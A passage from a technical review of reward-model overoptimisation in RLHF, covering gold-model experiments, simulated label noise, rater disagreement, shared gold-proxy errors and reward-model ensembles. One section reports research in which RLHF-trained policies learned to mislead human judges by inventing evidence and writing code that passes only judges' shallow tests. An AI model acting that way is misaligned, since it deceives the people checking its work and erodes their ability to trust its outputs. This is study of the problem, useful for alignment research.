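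Raychev and colleagues suggest that a gold model could become less reliable as text grows less like the human stories it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning may have little influence on how it judges such text, so it could fall back on the preferences of the pretrained model it started from. The researchers haven't tested this, but they propose having both models compare the same pairs of human stories, early policy stories and late policy stories. If the two models agreed more on the late stories, that would support the explanation, though it wouldn't show what people prefer.

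They did run a small check with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared the best policies trained against proxies that answered directly with the best policies trained against proxies that reasoned first, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of G points implies a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400)).

| Proxy size | Lead of direct answers, gold model | Implied win rate | Win rate, second judge |
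|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 135 points | 69% | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| 14B | 269 points | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) |

The second judge favoured direct answers in 42 of 80 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%, and Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive. It supports the method less than the gold ratings would predict. But those ratings are uncertain too. The low ends of their intervals imply win rates of only 57% and 68%, which samples this small can't rule out. The second judge also belongs to the same model family as the gold model and used different instructions, so its results can't show which of the two is closer to human opinion.

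In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that the synthetic results might not transfer because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, which would undermine the premise about separate errors. Their main caveat was the gap between people's labels and what people want. That gap would remain even if all five premises were true, because a perfect substitute for the raters would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

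Their warning about policies capable of manipulating the proxy also bears on the premise about unusual text. They thought this ability might bring an abrupt change, which a curve measured on weaker policies might not predict. An adversarial policy could also produce a different kind of text from a policy that had merely drifted, and a gold model that handled one kind well might not handle the other.

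### What each kind of claim needs

Some conclusions depend on the premises much less than others. In the table, "roughly" means that the claim can still hold if the premise is somewhat inaccurate.

| Claim | One fixed preference | Similar difficulty | Similar labels | Separate errors | Trust on unusual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decline can occur | Roughly | Roughly | No | No | No |
| A factor helps or harms | Roughly | Roughly | If the factor concerns labels | Roughly | Roughly |
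| One method beats another | Roughly | Roughly | If the methods handle noise differently | Closely | Closely |
| The curve has a given shape | Closely | Closely | Closely | Closely | Closely |
| Training should stop at a given KL divergence | Very closely | Very closely | Very closely | Very closely | Very closely |

The weakest claim is that optimising against a proxy can lower the score given by the labeller it learned from. A gold-model experiment is an example of this, so it proves the claim for one labeller without assuming anything about people. The same could happen with people if their preferences are reasonably stable and real reward models learn them imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed this decline with human labellers.

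Claims about the direction of an effect are fairly robust because constant errors cancel. If the gold model scores long answers too high by the same amount for every proxy size, the error doesn't affect comparisons between sizes. It biases the comparison only if it changes with the factor under study. The error might change with proxy size, because a larger proxy could learn more of the gold model's quirks as well as more of what people like, and both would raise the gold score.

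Rankings of methods are more fragile, since two methods can lead the policy to produce quite different kinds of text. If the gold model scores one kind too highly, it favours the method that produces that kind. The ranking can also depend on when training stops. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained against a fine-tuned reasoning proxy reached a higher peak than one trained against the same model without fine-tuning. By step 460 the order had reversed, with the first policy rated 501 and the second 542. If human ratings peaked at a different step from the gold ratings, people could rank the two methods the other way round.

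A claim about the shape of the curve also depends on the scale of the gold scores. Suppose a researcher replaces every gold score with its exponential. The order of the responses doesn't change, so deterministic labels, the proxy and the optimised policy all stay the same. But the average gold score at each distance changes, and a different formula may fit the curve. A gold model could therefore rank every pair of responses as people do and still give the wrong shape.

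Recommending a KL divergence at which to stop takes the greatest precision. For illustration, suppose that human preferences follow Gao and colleagues' two formulas with a = 1 and b = 0.25, and that the gold model is too generous to unfamiliar text by 0.2 standard deviations for each unit of d. The measured value of a is then 1.2, and a developer who stops at the gold peak goes too far:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
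|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the human peak | 4.0 | 403 |
| KL divergence at the gold peak | 5.8 | 1,998 |
| Human gain at the human peak | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Human gain at the gold peak | 0.96 | 2.2 |

The bias removes almost none of the possible gain with best-of-n, but more than half of it with reinforcement learning. People would still eventually see a decline with both methods, so the weakest claim holds despite an error that invalidates the strongest.

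Aouad and colleagues propose a rule of this demanding kind. They recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget would waste useful data, and a larger one would risk overoptimisation. Developers can't readily measure p, so they can use the rule to decide how much to raise the budget as the data grows, but not where to set it in the first place. With 500 times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by log 500, or about 6.2 nats. The gain they prove achievable depends instead on log(p√M), which would rise by only half as much. Their main fits test how the height of the gold peak grows with the data, not where the peak occurs. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

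### Gold models as a model system

The best defence of gold-model experiments compares them to biologists' work with fruit flies. Biologists use flies because they can control the conditions, repeat the experiment cheaply and look for mechanisms that they then check in other species. A gold model gives RLHF researchers similar control, because they can change one variable at a time and trace a fall in the gold score to the proxy.

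Researchers have also found similar patterns with different labellers and tasks, which makes the results less likely to come from the peculiarities of one labeller. Gao and colleagues saw much the same curves in the WebGPT question-answering setting, and Coste and colleagues qualitatively reproduced the original pattern with public models. Ackermann and colleagues' method still beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model.

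Researchers can also use gold models to screen out weak ideas before paying for human labels. The simulated labeller is consistent and its preferences are learnable, so a remedy that fails under these easy conditions often isn't worth testing on people. However, a remedy designed for noisy labels could look useless in a clean simulation, because Coste and colleagues found little overoptimisation in best-of-n without label noise.

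The strongest argument against the method is that researchers rely on the gold model most where they have checked it least. The gold model is probably most accurate near the initial policy, where there is little overoptimisation to measure. Researchers want to measure the overoptimisation that occurs far from the initial policy, but there the gold model's agreement with people on ordinary text no longer guarantees that its score tracks human opinion. Using several gold models only partly solves this problem, because they are all language models trained on similar kinds of text, and people may differ from all of them in the same direction.

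When researchers choose KL penalties, training checkpoints and methods by gold score, they are also optimising against the gold model, so Goodhart's law applies to their choices too. Raychev and colleagues, for example, usually had 47 snapshots of each policy and chose those with the highest gold ratings for their second judge to compare.

Researchers could address part of this objection with a small human check. They would show people pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from the policy when its gold score peaked and one from the end of training. With 400 independent comparisons, the 95% interval would be about ±5 percentage points, narrow enough to detect a 60% to 40% preference. The labels would cost $120 at the price Dubois and colleagues reported. They would show whether people also think the policy got worse, but finding when human ratings peak would still take thousands of labels.

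## How human labels differ from simulated ones

A person comparing two responses can click the wrong button, favour the longer answer out of habit, have unusual preferences, or believe a false claim. Most gold-model experiments simulate only wrong clicks or no errors. This omission matters most for consistent errors, because a proxy reward model learns them as if they were preferences, while it can recover from random errors with enough data.

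### Random error

Besides deterministic labels and Bradley-Terry sampling, researchers use fixed-rate flipping, which reverses the deterministic label with the same probability, ε, for every pair. Coste and colleagues used a rate of 25% in their noisy runs. The table gives the probability that the label favours the response with the higher gold score.

| Gap in gold score | Deterministic | Bradley-Terry | 25% flips |
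|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 52.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 73.1% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.3% | 75% |

If a simulated label matches the gold model's ranking with probability p, the log-odds of a correct label are log[ p / (1 − p) ]. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the gap between the two responses' gold rewards. If 25% of labels are flipped at random instead, they are ln 3, or about 1.1, however large the gap is. A labeller simulated with random flips prefers gibberish to a good answer as often as it prefers the slightly worse of two good answers. People surely disagree more about close pairs than about obvious ones, but the Bradley-Terry formula is only an assumption about how quickly their disagreement falls as the gap grows.

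Two datasets can have the same error rate but have their errors on very different pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a reward gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 3.7. Bradley-Terry sampling mislabels 47.5% of the close pairs and 2.4% of the distant ones, or about 25% overall. Flipping labels at a fixed rate of 25% produces the same total but mislabels about ten times as many distant pairs. Experiments with fixed-rate flips therefore probably contain too many errors on distant pairs and too few on close ones.

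A constant flip rate also gives the proxy a target that no set of scores can match. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. With a 25% flip rate, the labels imply a lead of 1.1 in all three comparisons, but if A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, A must lead C by 2.2. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, training with the usual loss gives leads of 0.76 for A over B, 0.76 for B over C and 1.51 for A over C, which are the wrong sizes but rank the responses correctly.

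The order survives because the flips are symmetric. If a label would favour response a with probability p before any flips, the probability afterwards is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the preference rate after flips, p′, is on the same side of 50% as the original rate, p. Flipping 25% of labels halves the distance from 50%, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels when p is near 50%. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 for 10% flips and 25 for 40% flips.

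If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, the majority of nine labels for a pair picks the better response 95% of the time, whatever the gap between the two gold scores. If labels are sampled from a Bradley-Terry model, reaching 95% takes one label for a gap of 3, eleven for a gap of 1, and more than 1,000 for a gap of 0.1. A proxy reward model usually gets only one label per pair and has to average over similar pairs, so with limited data even symmetric errors can increase overoptimisation.

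Researchers choose how much noise a simulation contains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled their known reward function so that the average Bradley-Terry probability was 0.9, and gave their method 2,000 sampled labels instead of the 1,000 it received when labels were noiseless. When a language model supplied the labels, they treated its choices as noiseless, reasoning that the Bradley-Terry model was meant to describe people. They left human labels to future work.

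### Systematic error

Suppose raters care about quality, q, but also have a taste for length, L, so that

P(a preferred to b) = σ( [q(a) − q(b)] + w × [L(a) − L(b)] ).

The proxy learns only from raters' choices, so with enough data and capacity its score converges on q + w·L, where q is quality and L is length, the function that makes those choices most probable. If w is 0.5 points per 100 words and one response is 0.4 points better but 150 words shorter, the longer response has a net lead of 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 points and wins 59% of the time. After 100 labels, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 49% to 68%, which leaves some doubt about which response raters favour. After 10,000 labels, the interval runs from 58% to 60%, so the extra data increases certainty in the wrong conclusion that the longer response is better. A preference for bulleted lists or a confident tone would have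 the same effect.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear regression model can stay biased however many labels of the same kind it is trained on. In the paper's example, the correct label depends on one feature. Half the training labels are correct, and the rest are too high or too low by δ, depending on the sign of a second, irrelevant feature. Even with unlimited data, ordinary training still gives the irrelevant feature a weight of δ/√(2π), or about 0.4δ. Training on a subset chosen to best predict a small set of trusted labels removes this bias in the limit.

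There is some evidence that people favour long, assertive or sycophantic answers. Driss and colleagues examined 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots, and found that users preferred the shorter answer in only 40.3% of cases. They caution that this doesn't show length caused the votes, since longer answers may also be more complete. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites separate studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. It also describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues with a reward model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The policy optimised against that model wrote long responses of lower quality.

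A researcher could build a bias toward longer responses into a gold-model experiment by adding 0.5 points per 100 words to the gold score before labelling, and then grade the policy with the original score. The gap between the two scores would show how much the bias had distorted the policy's behaviour.

### Simulated teachers with structured mistakes

Researchers in robot control have built labellers with more varied faults. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, point out that earlier work had tested methods on a teacher that never errs. Their benchmark has two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, each with a known reward. A simulated teacher compares two short clips, and the probability that it prefers clip 1 is

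σ( k × [S(1) − S(2)] ), where S = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) × reward at step t.

H is the number of steps in a clip, and k sets how closely the teacher follows the scores. (The paper calls it β.) When γ is below 1, the teacher gives less weight to the beginning of a clip than to the end. Lee and colleagues change one thing at a time:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
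| Stochastic | Samples its choice from the formula with k = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the oracle's choices |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so the last steps count most |

The myopic teacher's errors are systematic. For example, one 50-step clip might earn 1 point per step for the first 40 steps and then nothing, while another earns nothing for 40 steps and then 1 point per step. Their totals are 40 and 10, but the myopic teacher scores them 3.4 and 6.5. It picks the worse clip every time, so repeating the comparison doesn't correct the error.

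Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs each, and compared the results with training on the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, which never give a wrong label, but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Softening the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 helped only marginally. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. This counts against forcing a choice on every near-tie, as the deterministic rule for gold-model labels does.

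Lee and colleagues' summary of their B-Pref results does not mention the myopic teacher, so the benchmark gives clearer evidence about random errors than about systematic ones. They acknowledge that no single fault may match how a person behaves, and they suggest combining several. Their tasks involve no language, so B-Pref can't show which faults matter most in judging text. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, reuses B-Pref's simpler oracle, equal and mistake teachers.

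### Disagreement between people

Raters can all label accurately and still give a misleading result when they want different things. Suppose that replacing response B with response A benefits 60% of people by 1 unit and harms the other 40% by 3. If everyone votes for the response that suits them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The average effect of the change is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

If 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, a reward model fitted to their votes scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The votes record which response each rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

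Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This makes the chatbot slightly more useful to most users but much less useful to the students who need the grant.

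Income is the hidden context here, but the term also covers differences in the instructions raters receive, such as when a developer combines labels from raters told to reward helpfulness with labels from raters told to reward harmlessness. It even covers a rater's momentary misjudgement, so random error is a special case of hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats each of the others. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

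The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose the 60% rank the responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, although most people still prefer A to B. With the same people but without C in the data, it would have ranked A first. Here, adding C favours the response with the better average effect, but adding a different response could do the opposite.

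A single gold model gives each response one score, so it does not represent the two groups separately. If it scores A 0.41 higher than B and the researcher samples labels from the Bradley-Terry model, A again wins 60% of its comparisons with B. On this pair, a proxy would receive the same training data from the gold model as from the people. The difference appears only in the evaluation, where moving from B to A raises the gold score but leaves the people 0.6 units worse off on average. If the researcher instead always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, the labels would not show that B wins 40% of the human comparisons.

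Researchers could represent disagreement between groups of raters by giving each group its own scoring function. They would use a randomly chosen group's function to produce each label, then grade the policy on its average benefit and its benefit to the worst-off group. Comparing one group's gain with another's loss would be the hard part, because preference votes don't contain the information needed to do it.

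Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model so that it estimates a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution can indicate that people may disagree about the response. They trained the model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which, and it detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

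### Raters who approve what looks right

A rater who wants a correct answer can also approve a wrong one because it looks correct. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this more common. They compared whether an output was correct, whether people approved it, and the reward the policy received in training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. The researchers used PPO to optimise the policies, which had 7 billion parameters and were small even for that year.

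For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models trained on human labels: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and a general one trained on Arena votes. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how people checked programs and found an average of 2.4 simple tests written per program. They imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This simulated rater's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

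The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
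| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than guessing between two answers, which gives an error rate of 50%. The last row covers only questions and problems that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, and its failures after RLHF were more convincing.

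Judges' comments and the outputs suggested how this happened. On the questions, the policy became better at inventing or selecting evidence and stopped contradicting itself. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests judges were likely to try. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the judge's first test. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote.

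Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they trained the policy on correctness itself. Correctness improved, and judges' approval rate for wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the effect, and that RLHF doesn't inevitably make errors more persuasive. Careless judging doesn't explain the results. Judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

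The time limit makes the question-answering result less general. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so the judges could only search the passage for support. With more time, they would probably have caught some of the false arguments. However, Wen and colleagues note that public votes often come from untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on each comparison.

### Adding a third level

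In an ordinary gold-model experiment, the labeller can't mistake a wrong response for a right one, because its judgement defines what is right. To reproduce that mistake, a researcher needs a truth that can be checked, a labeller that sometimes gets it wrong, and a proxy trained on the labeller's choices.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the full set of tests determines whether a program is correct, and the two easiest tests act as the fallible labeller. The policy received the labeller's verdict directly, without a learned proxy in between. Adding a proxy would take little extra work. The researcher would use the two-test labeller to compare pairs of programs, train a proxy on the results, optimise a policy against it, and plot the policy's scores on the proxy, the two tests and the full set.

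| Proxy score | Labeller's approval | Checked truth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The policy exploits the proxy's errors |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | The policy exploits the labeller's errors |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy is improving |

An experiment with two levels lacks the column for checked truth and would report the bottom two rows as the same success.

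Some existing experiments already train on faulty labels but grade the policy accurately. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels but graded with clean gold scores, and Lee and colleagues graded with the true reward whatever the teacher's faults. The labellers in these experiments mostly lack a weakness that the policy can exploit. A random flip is equally likely whatever the response contains, so a policy cannot gain approval by learning to cause flips. A labeller that runs only two tests, however, always misses errors that those tests don't cover, and a policy can learn to exploit this.

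The main limitation is that correctness must be checkable, as it is for programs, mathematics and questions with agreed answers, but not for advice or stories. For advice and stories, a researcher could let a strong gold model grade the whole response while a weaker labeller sees only part of it. This would imitate a hurried reader who misses part of the response, but the gold model's preferences would again define what counts as correct. The simulated labeller also has to make the same mistakes as people. Wen and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 is encouraging, but it is weak evidence on whether people and the two-test rule would approve the same wrong programs.

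### The current distance between machine and human labels

In an October 2026 study, Driss and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, to pick the better response in each of the 155,577 Arena comparisons, which exclude ties and longer conversations. It agreed with the user's vote 68.12% of the time. Gemini was a prompted judge rather than a gold reward model trained on human comparisons, so this figure suggests how often simulated and human labels may differ but doesn't measure the difference for any gold model in use.

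The figure doesn't show who was wrong. Suppose each pair has a better response, that users pick it with probability p and Gemini with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and very different values produce the same 68%:

| Users pick the better response | Gemini picks the better response | Users and Gemini agree | Two users would agree |
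|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 100% | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 100% | 68% | 68% | 100% |

Second votes on the same pairs would distinguish these cases, but Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so a pair doesn't normally get a second vote. Gemini's 68% agreement with users is within the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues give as usual for agreement between annotators, so Gemini may agree with a user about as often as another person would.

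Driss and colleagues' training experiments suggest that human votes and Gemini's labels aren't interchangeable. A reward model trained on 45,000 human votes had a lower loss when predicting held-out votes on expert prompts than one trained on 110,000 of Gemini's labels. Training on both sets with every label weighted equally was no better than training on the human votes alone. The combination did best only after the researchers learned a separate weight for each example, using a small set of trusted votes as the target.

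Random error alone would explain this only if Gemini's labels were much noisier than the users' votes. A label that is right with probability q carries roughly (2q − 1)² as much information as a perfect one. For 110,000 of Gemini's labels to carry less information than 45,000 votes while matching 68% of votes, Gemini would have to be right less than about 74% of the time and users more than about 88%. Two users would then agree at least 78% of the time, which is above the usual range.

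A consistent difference in preferences is a more natural explanation, since extra labels don't remove it. Overconfidence is another. If Gemini labels close pairs the same way every time, its labels will inflate the reward model's score gaps, as deterministic labels do, and raise the model's loss on human votes even where it ranks the responses correctly. Comparing the two reward models' accuracy, which ignores the size of the score gaps, would help distinguish these explanations.

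## Errors that the gold and proxy models share

A shared error is a mistake about human preferences that both the gold model and the proxy make. Suppose both models score answers higher for a confident tone, but people don't care about tone. As optimisation makes the policy's answers sound more confident, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. The gap between the two scores reveals only the errors that the models don't share.

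### How the gold score hides a shared error

The formula for regressional Goodhart shows how large the effect can be. Let H be the human value of a response, S the shared error and E the proxy's own error, all independent and normal with an average of zero. Then

gold score = H + S

proxy score = H + S + E.

Let the variances be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so that the proxy score has a variance of 2. Among responses whose proxy score is one unit above average, each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

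| Part of the proxy score | Variance | Expected rise per unit of proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Human value | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shared error | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Proxy's own error | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The proxy score rises by 1.00, the gold score by 0.75, and human value by 0.50. A researcher who can't measure human value and relies on the gold score would conclude that a quarter of the proxy's gain was spurious, when half of it was. Testing on more prompts would make the 0.75 estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 0.50.

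A more accurate proxy makes shared errors harder to notice. If the proxy had no error of its own, it would match the gold model exactly and the experiment would show no overoptimisation, even though a third of the gain in both scores would still be error. Training on gold labels moves the proxy closer to this match, because the labels contain the gold model's mistakes and a proxy with enough data and capacity learns them. A gold-model experiment can therefore produce shared errors even when the two models started with nothing in common.

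Shared error undermines some conclusions less than others. In this example, the human gain is two-thirds of the gold gain however large the proxy's own error is, so if several proxies differ only in that error, the gold score ranks them as people would. The √(log M) growth that Aouad and colleagues measured in the peak gold score could also hold for human value. If their proxies learned about human value only through the gold labels, and the gold model's error were independent and normal, the human gain would be a fixed fraction of the gold gain at every M, and the human curve would be lower but have the same shape.

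Rankings go wrong when methods differ in how much of the shared error their proxies pick up. Suppose method A produces the proxy above, while method B produces one that avoids the shared error but has more error of its own, with a variance of 0.8. For responses one standard deviation above average in proxy score, the expected gains are:

| | Gold score | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.06 | 0.71 |
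| Method B | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gold model scores method A's responses much higher than method B's, although people would slightly prefer B's. B scores lower because its proxy did not learn the gold model's error.

With independent normal errors, selection can't lower the average human value. Real errors may be small on ordinary text and grow as the policy moves away from it. Human value could then fall while the gold score keeps rising.

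### Preferences inherited from the base model

Reward models are built from language models and inherit some of their scoring habits from them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma open model families. The models scored single-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

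The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons.

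These tests used very short answers, and the controlled training runs used only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. The results still matter for gold-model experiments, which often use less data. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on at most 90,000 comparisons, and Raychev and colleagues had about 22,000. In both experiments, the gold model belonged to the same family as the proxies, so its labels might have reinforced the family's tendencies where human labels would have weakened them.

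An appendix to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a related effect on longer text. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did, and differences in training data did not explain this. A gold model from the policy's family may therefore overrate the initial policy's style. This would matter little when comparing two policies that started from the same model. But as a policy moved away from that style, the gold score could fall faster than human opinion, so shared origins can exaggerate overoptimisation as well as hide it.

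Aouad and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies, so tendencies the gold model got from Llama could reach the proxies only through the labels. However, any tendency specific to Qwen3 then counts as proxy error, even where it is closer to what people want.

### Reward models from the same pretraining run

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much error reward models share when they come from the same pretraining run. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and which sample of a common text collection they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward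 models for each size and task.

Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward model judged whether the article supported the summary.

On ordinary held-out data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The differences emerged when the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of n responses and then scored its choices with the others. The table gives the rise in average score over a single random response:

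| Task and reward model size | Scored by the selecting model | Scored by others from the same run | Scored by models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64, 220M | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64, 770M | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64, 3B | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Assistant replies, n = 32, 220M | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Assistant replies, n = 32, 770M | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
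| Assistant replies, n = 32, 3B | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

For Reddit summaries at 3 billion parameters, the selecting model's score rose by 0.53 more than the scores from models in other runs. Models from the same run reproduced about half of that excess (0.28), and across the six rows they reproduced 41% to 73% of it. A researcher who graded the choices with a model from the same run would therefore miss much of the selecting model's error. Models from other runs overrated the choices less, but they could also be wrong about what people prefer, because they learned from the same comparisons.

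The reward models' choices also depended on their pretraining run. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same run and 26% if they did not. As reinforcement learning went on, pairs of reward models ranked the policy's summaries less and less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different runs.

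### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

If reward models from different runs make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Coste and colleagues used the second kind.

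To judge the results, they trained a larger T5 reward model on the same human comparisons. By its scores, Reddit summaries that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose from 64 samples beat the initial policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from the same run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90.0%. For assistant replies chosen from 32 samples, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

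Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and produced clear overoptimisation. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average score for assistant replies when the policy trained against the smallest reward models:

| Strength of KL penalty | Single reward model | Average of five, same run | Average of five, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
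| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble from different runs held up best, but its score still fell when the penalty was weakest. With larger reward models, the scores of such ensembles did not fall.

The larger T5 model was a doubtful judge because it had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to check. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a large Google model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to compare the new policy's responses with the initial policy's. The ensembles still beat the single models, but PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the initial one. The researchers concluded that a judge fine-tuned on the same preference data can overestimate the policy's performance. PaLM 2 may have errors of its own, and the assistant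 policy was a small PaLM 2 model, although both responses in each comparison came from such a model.

They then examined what the policies wrote, and found five changes that ensembles did not prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the human comparison data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
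- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries also left out more of the numbers.

These habits appeared in policies trained against ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, so changing the pretraining seed was not enough to remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had begun to produce text on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Because the models' scores agreed, a reward based on their disagreement did not reveal the error.

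Estimating uncertainty from a single proxy has a similar limitation. Ono and colleagues compare each response's proxy score with the average for responses to the same prompt. They calculate how much the proxy's final layer would have to change to move the response to the other side of that average, and they give less weight to responses that need only a small change. But an error that the proxy shares with the gold model can put a response so far above the average that no small change would move it below, and the method then doesn't reduce that response's weight.

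### When the gold model and the proxy belong to one family

A gold model and a smaller proxy from the same family usually come from separate pretraining runs, because each size needs its own. They therefore resemble Eisenstein and colleagues' models from different runs more than those from the same run, so the largest overlaps in the first table above may not apply to them. But the models from different runs shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of human labels, and when combined they still rewarded unwanted lists and padding.

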